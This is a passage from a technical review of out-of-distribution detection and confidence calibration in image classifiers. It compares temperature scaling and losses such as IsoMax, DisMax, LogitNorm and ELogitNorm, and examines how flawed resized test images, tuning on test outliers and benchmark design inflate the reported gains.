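Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number T after training:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Changing the temperature doesn't affect the predicted class or the accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which is usually what a softmax-trained network needs. The networks here are underconfident, so they need a temperature below 1.

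In the earlier IsoMax example, with distances of 1 and 2, the top probability was 0.9996 with the training scale (T = 0.1) and 0.23 without it (T = 1). At T = 0.2, it is 0.94. If the network classifies 94% of such images correctly, T = 0.2 is roughly calibrated for them. The user chooses a single T as a compromise across all images by comparing confidence with accuracy on held-out labelled data.

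Wei and colleagues fitted T in this way for both losses.

| Trained on | Softmax, raw | Softmax, fitted T | LogitNorm, raw | LogitNorm, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.20% | 0.66% | 66.95% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.69% | 2.18% | 70.45% | 1.67% |

The fit removes nearly all of LogitNorm's calibration error, so the low confidences came mostly from a wrong overall scale. Wei and colleagues conclude that LogitNorm is better calibrated after scaling, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is too small to support this. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has some ECE on a finite test set, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If 8,800 of 10,000 images fall in the most confident bin and the other 1,200 are spread evenly over ten lower bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.5%. Both 0.41% and 0.66% are therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated classifier would score.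 The difference on CIFAR-100 is larger, but Wei and colleagues give no error margins for it.

### DisMax's temperature fit

Macêdo and colleagues removed the entropic scale from DisMax and then fit its temperature, searching between 0.001 and 100. They treated the softmax loss and IsoMax+ the same way, so this table gives a fair comparison of the ECE after fitting.

| Trained on | Network | Softmax | IsoMax+ | DisMax, no tiles | DisMax, tiles |
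|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.45% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.60% | 0.53% | – | 0.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large wide ResNet | 0.38% | 0.34% | – | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 1.55% | 1.08% | – | 1.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 2.68% | 1.90% | – | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | Large wide ResNet | 2.72% | 1.88% | – | 1.43% |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | 1.10% | 0.90% | 1.25% | 1.63% |
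| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | 2.12% | 1.49% | 1.56% | 2.60% |
| TinyImageNet | Large wide ResNet | 1.56% | 1.19% | 1.12% | 2.56% |

On CIFAR-10, all the losses have an ECE near the level expected from chance. On the harder datasets, IsoMax+ improves on the softmax loss more consistently than DisMax does, with a lower ECE on all six networks. DisMax with tiles has a clearly lower ECE than the softmax loss for two networks on CIFAR-100 but a higher ECE for all three on TinyImageNet.

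These values may be slightly optimistic. Macêdo and colleagues say they built their test sets from the ID validation sets, so they probably fitted T and measured the ECE on the same images. Macêdo and Ludermir had criticized Hsu and colleagues for reusing validation data in this way. Fitting only T can't overfit 10,000 images by much, but the values on CIFAR-10 are so small that even a slight advantage could change the ranking.

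Macêdo and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) for DisMax of 0.43% on CIFAR-10 and 1.43% on CIFAR-100, lower than for the competing methods they list. A deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, has 1.0% and 2.1%. SNGP has 1.8% and 2.5%, and DUQ has 3.4% and 11.9%. Both are single-network methods with distance-based output layers. However, the competing figures come from the SNGP paper, whereas Macêdo and colleagues fitted a temperature to their own networks. With the same fit, an ordinary softmax network reached 0.38% on CIFAR-10, so the fitting could explain most of DisMax's advantage there.

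### ELogitNorm is well calibrated only with its own scaling

Another way to correct the probabilities is to keep the training-time scaling at inference. Ding and colleagues measured the ECE of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for every combination of three kinds of logit and three training losses.

| Training loss | Raw logits | LogitNorm's scaling | ELogitNorm's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
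| Softmax | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23.3% |
| LogitNorm | 58.7% | 4.1% | 52.3% |
| ELogitNorm | 26.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

The ELogitNorm paper says that the method has "the lowest ECE regardless of the loss function or scaling strategy", but this is true in only one of the three columns. The softmax loss has the lowest ECE with raw logits, and LogitNorm has the lowest with its own scaling. On raw logits, ELogitNorm's ECE is eight times that of the softmax loss. Most of it must come from underconfidence, because overconfidence can't contribute more than the network's error rate of about 5%.

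The middle column contains little information about calibration. LogitNorm's scaling gives all logit vectors the same length, so nearly every prediction is almost certain. A classifier that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the values in this column are close to the networks' error rates of 5% to 6%.

The table does show that ELogitNorm has the lowest calibration error when each network uses the scaling that suits it best, at 1.8% compared with 3.3% and 4.1%. It needs no fitted temperature, which is useful when labelled data are scarce. But the comparison omits temperature scaling for the other two losses, and Wei and colleagues used it to bring both errors below 0.7% on a different network. Users who can set aside some labelled images therefore have little reason to choose ELogitNorm for its calibration.

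### Does fitting a temperature count as tuning?

Fitting T avoids the main drawbacks of tuning, but it requires labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. Macêdo and colleagues pointed out in their criticism of Generalized ODIN that such images have to come out of the training set, which would probably lower accuracy. The same objection applies to their own temperature, though fitting a single number takes relatively few images.

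Generalized ODIN's perturbation size is also set using ID data without retraining, yet Macêdo and Ludermir count that as tuning. The best reason to treat the temperature T differently is that detection may not depend on it. The largest cosine and the smallest distance between normalized vectors are the same for every T, so Scaled Cosine and IsoMax+ can detect OOD inputs before anyone fits it. Entropy and maximum-probability scores do change with T, so fitting T becomes part of building the detector unless those scores use the default T.

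### Calibration on ID data and OOD inputs

An OOD image from an unknown class has no correct answer among the known classes, so any confidence above zero is too high. The ECE doesn't measure this overconfidence because it uses only ID images. Temperature scaling does little to separate ID from OOD images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, applying it to softmax-trained networks raised the far-OOD AUROC of maximum probability from 90.7% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.8% to 78.7% on CIFAR-100. The largest gain was on ImageNet, from 85.2% to 87.6%.

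With the new losses, calibration can raise the network's confidence on OOD inputs. At the average logit lengths in Wei and colleagues' LogitNorm network, confidence can reach at most 0.35 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.16 for house numbers, which belong to no known class. A temperature of 0.30 raises the limit for CIFAR-10 images to 0.95, which suits a classifier that is right 95% of the time, but it also raises the limit for house numbers to 0.38.

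Removing the scale improved IsoMax's detection, but a fitted temperature below 1 partly restores it. The entropic score may therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs less well when computed from calibrated probabilities than from raw ones.

### What to use as confidence and as an OOD score

A deployed classifier should therefore compute both an OOD score and a calibrated probability that its prediction is correct from the same forward pass. The OOD score should come from the outputs before calibration, such as the smallest distance for IsoMax+, the largest cosine for Scaled Cosine or the raw maximum probability for LogitNorm. The user shouldn't present this score as the probability that the prediction is correct.

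If the system accepts the input, it can report the predicted class with a confidence from the temperature-scaled softmax. With ELogitNorm, this confidence can instead come from dividing the logits by the average distance to the decision boundaries. The OOD score should not use this division, because it would largely remove the useful signal in feature length.

Checking calibration on accepted images alone is also useful, because the threshold rejects some in-distribution images and the remaining ones may be easier to classify.

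The reported confidence still applies only if the input belongs to a known class. Users can correct for this if they can estimate how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 20% of inputs are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. About 86% of accepted inputs are then ID, so a confidence of 0.95 should on average fall to about 0.82. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, it falls to 0.94.

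## How the choice of test images affects the reported gains

Many of the results so far come from TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. Researchers often downloaded them already resized from the code repository of ODIN, the detector that perturbs its inputs. These files have defects, so a detector can do well on them by picking up traces of the processing rather than what the images show.

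### Artificial noise in the resized files

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, describe a detector trained to tell images apart from rotated copies of themselves. In an appendix they point out that the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing step. To show how much this matters, they built a detector with no neural network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives the image's total variation, and compares the result with the average for the training images:

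$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad s(x) = \Bigl|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Bigr| .$$

A noisy image has a high total variation and therefore a high score. Tack and colleagues also made corrected test sets with a standard resizing function. The corrected LSUN set has 1,000 images from each of ten scene classes. The corrected ImageNet set has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliners and ambulances.

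The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Both networks are ResNet-18s that use maximum probability as the score.

| OOD images | Smoothness statistic | Softmax loss | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original files | 95.7% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| TinyImageNet, original files | 90.5% | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
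| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 96.5% |

The smoothness statistic beats the softmax network on the original files but is close to guessing on the corrected sets. CSI's lead over the softmax loss also shrinks, from 5.6 to 4.6 points on LSUN and from 7.9 to 5.0 on ImageNet, so the artefacts account for only part of its gain.

SVHN doesn't have this flaw, yet the statistic still reaches 85.9%, probably because close-ups of house numbers contain large plain areas. Those areas are a real property of the images, but they make a high score on SVHN weak evidence that a network can recognize unfamiliar objects.

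### The same photographs resized in four ways

The corrected sets and the original files contain different photographs, so some of the change could come from what the photographs show. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) avoided this by resizing the same 10,000 LSUN images with four methods.

Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels across leaves one pixel for every 64 in the original. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one of the 64, so adjacent pixels in the result were eight apart in the original and may differ sharply. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos resizing take weighted averages, which makes the result smoother. Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider the nearest-neighbour version the most similar to the popular LSUN files.

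They tested four detectors with ResNet-34s: maximum probability, the energy score, Gram matrices, and their own anchoring method. The Gram matrix method checks for unusual activations inside the network. Anchoring describes each image by its difference from several training images, and raises the temperature when the resulting predictions disagree. The table gives the FPR95 for two of the resizing methods.

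| Detector | CIFAR-10, nearest | CIFAR-10, bicubic | CIFAR-100, nearest | CIFAR-100, bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 41.5% | 45.5% | 69.0% | 84.0% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 49.0% | 38.7% | 77.6% |
| Anchoring | 7.1% | 13.9% | 51.1% | 74.0% |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Gram matrices seem almost perfect on the nearest-neighbour images but do worse than maximum probability on the bicubic ones. The same change in resizing cuts the energy score's lead on CIFAR-100 from 16.6 points to 0.7. Anchoring keeps most of its lead on CIFAR-10, so some gains remain with better resizing.

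ODIN's gains may not hold on the corrected test images. On the resized LSUN files, Techapanurak and colleagues found that ODIN raised a DenseNet's AUROC from 94.3% to 98.4%. In *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, Cho, Seol and Lee (2021) used the corrected LSUN images with a ResNet-34. ODIN's AUROC was 83.2%, slightly below the 84.3% achieved by maximum probability.

### A black frame around the cropped files

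ODIN's repository also contains cropped versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which avoid resizing. Techapanurak and colleagues found a black frame two pixels wide around each of these images. The files are 36 pixels across instead of 32, which suggests that the frame was a mistake. The researchers removed the frame and report results with and without it.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on cropped LSUN, removing the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.7% to 87.9% and maximum probability's from 82.9% to 78.5%. Scaled Cosine's fell only from 96.7% to 95.5%, so testing with the frame had understated the new loss's lead over maximum probability as 14 points instead of 17.

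### Which replacement-loss results depend on these files

Techapanurak and colleagues took their images from ODIN's repository. The experiments on Generalized ODIN, the IsoMax family and LogitNorm use datasets with the same names and sizes, and probably the same files. The table separates these images, including iSUN, from the other OOD images in each set of experiments. iSUN comes from the same repository, but Tack and colleagues did not check it.

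| Loss | Probably from ODIN's repository | Other OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled Cosine | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN | SVHN, food photographs |
| Generalized ODIN | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN | SVHN, DomainNet |
| IsoMax, IsoMax+, DisMax | TinyImageNet, LSUN | SVHN, CIFAR |
| LogitNorm | LSUN, iSUN | SVHN, textures, Places365 |

ELogitNorm's main results are on the OpenOOD benchmark, which leaves out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files.

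The original IsoMax's gains on CIFAR-100 depend the most on the suspect files. With a DenseNet at the usual threshold, its whole gain is on those files, although its AUROC on SVHN did rise. DisMax has a similar problem on CIFAR-100, where it improves on IsoMax+ by a large margin on TinyImageNet and LSUN but by little or nothing on SVHN. The advantage of IsoMax+ over the softmax loss is more secure, because with a DenseNet it is at least as large on SVHN as on LSUN.

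LogitNorm's published figures are detailed enough to average SVHN, textures and Places365 separately. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, LogitNorm lowers the average FPR95 on these three datasets from 58.2% to 22.7%, a slightly larger gain than on all six. With CIFAR-100, the gain is 16 points on these three, compared with 21 on all six, and SVHN accounts for two thirds of the 16 points.

Techapanurak and colleagues tested Scaled Cosine on two sets of photographs that they resized themselves, STL-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and a set of food images. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the method raised the AUROC by 13.8 points on STL-10 and 6.4 on food, compared with 20.8 on the resized TinyImageNet files. The images also differ in content, so the artefacts may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gains on the repository's files are probably a poor guide to the gains on ordinary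 photographs.

### Tuning on the outliers used for testing

Like faulty images, tuning on OOD data makes reported results too optimistic. Earlier researchers often tuned a detector on part of an OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for every pair of ID and OOD datasets, so the detector's settings always suited the outliers in the test.

Shafaei and colleagues proposed a less biased evaluation that requires several OOD datasets. The researcher tunes the detector on one dataset, tests it on each of the others, and repeats this until every dataset has been used for tuning. The results show how well the detector detects unanticipated outliers.

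Techapanurak and colleagues compared the two procedures. The table gives the AUROC for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with the resized TinyImageNet files as the OOD images. The last column is the average over the datasets used for tuning.

| Detector | Tuned on the same OOD dataset | Tuned on other OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| ODIN | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.8% | 75.3% |
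| Scaled Cosine | 97.8% | 97.8% |

When methods can't be tuned on the test outliers, the Mahalanobis method goes from nearly matching Scaled Cosine to doing worse than maximum probability. Maximum probability and Scaled Cosine have nothing to tune, so their results stay the same. Comparisons that let competitors tune on the test outliers therefore understate the advantage of a loss that needs no tuning.

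The remedy works only if the datasets really differ. Resized LSUN and resized TinyImageNet share a defect, so tuning on one prepares a detector for the other. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method detected resized TinyImageNet best after tuning on sets such as resized LSUN, iSUN or plain Gaussian noise, as one would expect if it was responding to noise. It detected Fashion-MNIST best after tuning on handwritten digits and letters.

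They also tested an ensemble of five networks, each trained with some of the known classes as artificial outliers. The ensemble's inventors had tuned it on iSUN. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was 97.8% on resized TinyImageNet but only 75.8% on SVHN.

This evaluation also does not cover choices that a method's inventors make before publishing. Techapanurak and colleagues justified their output layer, including its exemption from weight decay, with a comparison on resized TinyImageNet, which is also one of their main test sets. A user has nothing left to tune, but the design may suit those images better than others.

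### Reused validation images in Generalized ODIN

A milder version of the same concern applies to Generalized ODIN, which sets the size of its perturbation with held-out ID images. CIFAR has no official validation set, and Macêdo and Ludermir objected that the experiments used the same CIFAR images for validation and testing. *OpenOOD v1.5* likewise lists Generalized ODIN among methods whose settings came from test samples.

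The effect is probably small, because Hsu and colleagues chose only one number this way and the perturbation contributed little to detection on CIFAR-10. Their choice is much less serious than tuning several settings on the test outliers, though a separate validation set would have removed the doubt.

### Rankings that change with the data

Even with sound test images and fair tuning, the best detector on one dataset may not be the best on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They trained every ResNet-34 in the same way and used no outliers for tuning. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis method had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12, and ODIN had a higher AUROC than maximum probability on 14.

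The ranking of the methods also depended on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the ID images, the Mahalanobis method beat ODIN on only 3 pairs and lost to maximum probability on 9. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which describes how features spread in each direction and takes many images to estimate. The rankings remained inconsistent even when ODIN and the Mahalanobis method were tuned on outliers.

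Two invented datasets show why no ranking can hold in every case. Each has two in-distribution (ID) classes in a plane that a linear classifier separates perfectly.

- In one, the OOD points lie far from the training points and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so maximum probability has an AUROC of 0%. The distance to the nearest training point has 100%.
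- In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points. Maximum probability now has an AUROC of 100%, while the distance score has 32.5%.

Tajwar and colleagues did not test replacement losses, but the ranking of these methods also varies by dataset. In the far-OOD results of *OpenOOD v1.5*, LogitNorm has a higher AUROC than Generalized ODIN on CIFAR-10 (96.7% against 95.5%) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (81.5% against 85.7%). Average results therefore depend on which datasets the researchers include. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the task as usually defined is too broad, and recommend studying narrower settings in which one method might consistently perform best.

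### How OpenOOD arranges its test images

OpenOOD instead keeps the broad task and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show distinct objects. The far-OOD images are MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, textures and Places365 scenes. OpenOOD excludes 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlaps with the known classes.

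CIFAR-100 is an especially useful test because it comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector can't rely on differences in processing. The smoothness statistic scores only 52.1% on it. The replacement losses gain much less on near-OOD images like these.

Because ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied, the developers couldn't easily divide the datasets by content, so they grouped them by measured difficulty. The finding that near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly true by definition. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The far-OOD group contains plants from iNaturalist, textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O.

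The benchmark also keeps images for training, tuning and testing apart. For the two CIFAR datasets, the division is as follows:

- **ID images.** Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 serve for validation and 9,000 for testing.
- **Training outliers.** Methods that train on outliers use 597 ImageNet classes. The developers started from the 800 that are not in TinyImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes.
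- **Validation outliers.** Tuning uses 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes, which the developers then exclude from the test set.

In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test outliers shared some classes. A network could then learn to recognize the test classes directly, which turned OOD detection into ordinary classification. The new division separates the classes, but the CIFAR validation outliers still come from TinyImageNet, which is also one of the near-OOD test sets. Tuning could therefore favour a detector that responds to how those images were made, and losses with nothing to tune can't benefit from this.

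## Failures on similar classes, larger images and other data

Replacement losses help much less with near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 images for a network trained on CIFAR-100. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with DisMax flags up to 99% of resized TinyImageNet photographs but at most 22% of CIFAR-10 images. A DenseNet trained with the softmax loss flags about 18% of each.

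### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that Macêdo and colleagues flagged with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images (TNR@TPR95). Random guessing would flag 5%.

| Loss and score | DenseNet | ResNet-34 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum probability | 17.6% | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| IsoMax+, minimum distance | 17.2% | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| DisMax without tiles, minimum distance | 15.6% | 18.1% | 17.3% |
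| DisMax without tiles, maximum probability | 20.0% | 19.0% | 20.7% |
| DisMax with tiles, minimum distance | 16.6% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| DisMax with tiles, maximum probability | 22.1% | 22.0% | 24.6% |

On CIFAR-10 images, IsoMax+ did no better than the softmax loss with any of the three networks, although it flagged two to four times as many TinyImageNet images. The best version of DisMax gained between 2.6 and 4.5 points but still missed at least three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 images.

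Those best figures use maximum probability as the score, while DisMax's best far-OOD figures use its composite score, so the DenseNet's 99% and 22% come from two different detectors. Maximum probability may work better here because it falls when an input is about equally close to two prototypes, as a lorry might be to "bus" and "pickup truck". The minimum distance doesn't reflect this ambiguity because it depends only on the nearest prototype.

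Much of the small gain seems to depend on the tiled training images. Without them, DisMax with maximum probability beat the softmax loss on the DenseNet but not on the other two networks. The tiles alone aren't enough, since a ResNet-34 trained with the softmax loss flagged 18.5% with them and 19.4% without.

The new losses help when CIFAR-10 is the training set and CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers. Macêdo and colleagues measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 50%. IsoMax+ raised the score from 86.2% to 90.4% for the DenseNet and from 87.5% to 91.8% for the wide ResNet. With the datasets swapped, IsoMax+ left the DenseNet at 71.3% and lowered the wide ResNet from 75.4% to 73.0%, while DisMax reached 76.0% on the wide ResNet. SNGP, a slower method that also has a distance-based output layer, scored 80.1% in its own paper.

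### LogitNorm, ELogitNorm and other training methods

Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives the AUROC with maximum probability as the score.

| Trained on | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, LogitNorm | Near-OOD, ELogitNorm | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, LogitNorm | Far-OOD, ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
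| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

(The paper gives 92.9% for ELogitNorm's near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, but its figures for the two datasets average 92.4%.)

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm both improved far-OOD detection everywhere, but they slightly worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The harm on CIFAR-100 is easier to see in FPR95, the share of near-OOD images missed at the usual threshold, which rose from 54.8% to 62.9% with LogitNorm and to 59.5% with ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm's increase came entirely from CIFAR-10 images, where the share rose from 58.9% to 69.2%, while on TinyImageNet it fell by about one percentage point.

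Changing the score doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm lowered the near-OOD AUROC for all six post-hoc scores that Ding and colleagues tried, though by less than 0.1 points for the nearest-neighbour score. The tables in their supplement contradict its claim that the ELogitNorm versions consistently do better on both near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

In the ImageNet tests, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm did worse than the softmax loss on SSB-hard but better on NINCO. The AUROC on SSB-hard was 72.1% with the softmax loss, 67.5% with LogitNorm and 70.5% with ELogitNorm. On NINCO, it was 80.0% with the softmax loss, 81.7% with LogitNorm and 83.2% with ELogitNorm. The benchmark's average puts ELogitNorm slightly ahead of the softmax loss because it gives the two sets equal weight, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images. Weighting by number of images would give averages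 of 71.9% for ELogitNorm and 72.9% for the softmax loss.

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested ten training methods that use no outlier data, including Generalized ODIN and LogitNorm. On CIFAR-10, seven of them had a higher near-OOD AUROC than the softmax loss with maximum probability as the detection score. On ImageNet-200, none of the nine with results did. On the full ImageNet, two of seven did, by at most half a point. Generalized ODIN was among the methods that fell furthest below the softmax loss, scoring 77.3% against 83.3% on ImageNet-200, although its far-OOD AUROC was two points higher than that of the softmax loss.

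The benchmark's developers suggest that elaborate training methods may need larger models or more training time on large datasets. This is plausible for the full ImageNet, where they fine-tuned an existing network for only 30 epochs when a method had no published network. It is less convincing for CIFAR-100, where they trained the networks from scratch and LogitNorm still did worse than the softmax loss.

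AugMix, an ordinary data augmentation method that trains on blends of several altered copies of each image, did slightly better than ELogitNorm at near-OOD detection on ImageNet. With the softmax loss, it raised AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5%.

### Why similar classes are hard to detect

A replacement loss depends only on the images and labels of the known classes. Two users who train on the same photographs of cats and ships therefore get the same network, even if one will later receive chest X-rays and the other will receive foxes.

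Suppose the network has learned a feature with two coordinates, one that responds to fur and one to metal, and the cat prototype is at (3, 0). An X-ray has little of either and might give (0.2, 0.3). This feature is short, far from the prototype and poorly aligned with it, so a score based on length, distance or angle could flag it. A fox might give (2.8, 0.1). This feature has a length of 2.8, a distance of 0.22 from the cat prototype and a cosine of 0.999 with it, so the fox would be accepted as a cat under all three scores.

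If an out-of-distribution input has the same features as many real cats, a better output layer can't tell them apart. The network would need another coordinate, perhaps for muzzle shape, but it can separate cats from ships without one. A loss that makes features nearly identical within each class may even remove such details. This may partly explain why LogitNorm does worse than ELogitNorm on CIFAR-100, since ELogitNorm's features vary along more directions.

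The earlier estimates by Pearce and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, they attributed most of the shortfall in AUROC to overlap between ID and OOD features, and little to the softmax, which replacement losses were mainly designed to correct. With more known classes, a new class is also more likely to closely resemble one of them, which may be why near-OOD detection improved on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

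When Hsu and colleagues introduced Generalized ODIN, they wrote that without examples labelled as ID or OOD, "there is no principled way" to learn the probability that an input is ID. They compared the task to unsupervised learning, which also needs assumptions built into the model. Training on real outliers can replace some of these assumptions. Outlier exposure, which does this, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3% on CIFAR-100 in the OpenOOD tests, though the outliers it used resembled one of the two test sets.

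### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what an algorithm can guarantee if it trains only on ID data. Its output is a classifier h that gives each input either a known class or the label "OOD". If a share α of the inputs is OOD, the classifier's risk, or average loss, is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\mathrm{out}}(h),$$

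where the two terms on the right contain its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a family of problems if one algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the training set grows. It must do this at a rate that holds for every problem in the family.

Since the share of OOD inputs is unknown, the algorithm has to succeed for every α. Fang and colleagues prove that this is possible only if

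$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\mathrm{out}}(h) .$$

A single classifier must come as close as we like to both the best result on ID inputs and the best result on OOD inputs.

Overlap between ID and OOD inputs can break this condition. Suppose 20% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs are indistinguishable, and the classifier handles everything else perfectly. If each mistake has a loss of 1, accepting the ambiguous inputs has a risk of 0.2α and rejecting them has a risk of 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when OOD inputs are rare, but when α is 0.9, accepting has a risk of 0.18 and rejecting has a risk of 0.02. More ID training data can't determine which option is better, because it contains no information about α.

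AUROC doesn't depend on α, but overlap causes a different problem there. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can guarantee the best ranking for every possible kind of outlier. If some cats look like foxes and some lorries look like buses, the best ranking gives low scores to the fox-like cats when the outliers are foxes and to the bus-like lorries when they are buses. An algorithm that trains only on ID data has to choose one ranking without knowing which outliers will arrive.

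Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can remain unlearnable even when the ID and OOD regions don't overlap and the number of training examples needed is allowed to vary from problem to problem. The regions may lie arbitrarily close together, so a finite sample isn't enough to locate the boundary between them.

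If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID region also has a known maximum width, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many training examples are enough.

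Assuming a gap between ID and OOD data is reasonable for far-OOD detection, and Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. Near-OOD inputs, however, may leave no useful gap. Even with a gap, the number of regions of radius τ needed to cover the ID data can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is of little direct use for raw images. A good feature space could have fewer relevant dimensions and a wider gap, but a replacement loss doesn't ensure either.

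The theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't imply that near-OOD detection must fail on a particular pair of datasets. LogitNorm's 92.3% on CIFAR-10, for example, is a good result. Fang and colleagues advise designing different algorithms for different situations.

### Larger images

Macêdo and colleagues also trained networks on TinyImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR images, and used ImageNet-O as the near-OOD test set. The table gives the AUROC.

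| Network | Softmax | IsoMax+ | DisMax, no tiles | DisMax, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 64.0% | 72.3% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 69.5% | 73.9% | 79.0% | 72.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 68.2% | 76.5% | 81.1% | 73.8% |

Here the new losses gained much more than they did on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. But tiled training images, which had helped on CIFAR-100, lowered the AUROC in all twelve combinations of three networks and four OOD datasets. For the wide ResNet, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images fell from 98.2% to 83.6%, slightly below the softmax loss's 84.1%.

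Macêdo and colleagues suggest that tiles may be unnecessary for large images. However, image size may not be the reason, since TinyImageNet also has different photographs and twice as many classes as CIFAR-100.

A ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet with DisMax, without tiles, reached 69.6% accuracy, almost the same as the softmax network's 69.9%. Detection of ImageNet-O outliers improved greatly. The AUROC rose from 52.4% to 75.8%, and the share of outliers flagged at the usual threshold rose from 1.2% to 19.1%, though the detector still missed about four in five.

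The way ImageNet-O was built probably exaggerates the gain. The dataset consists of images from other classes that a softmax-trained ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. This explains why the softmax network in the comparison did little better than guessing by AUROC, and worse than guessing at the threshold. A network with a different output layer and score may make different mistakes, so it has an advantage on images chosen this way. Images that are hard for a softmax network also don't necessarily resemble a known class as closely as a fox resembles a cat.

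The ImageNet result covers only one network and one OOD dataset, and it has no error margins. The main results of *OpenOOD v1.5* don't include any of the IsoMax losses, so they don't show whether DisMax would keep its lead on SSB-hard or NINCO.

### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

An input can also differ from the training data in style while still showing a known class, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. Most users would want the system to accept such an image, at least if the system can still classify it.

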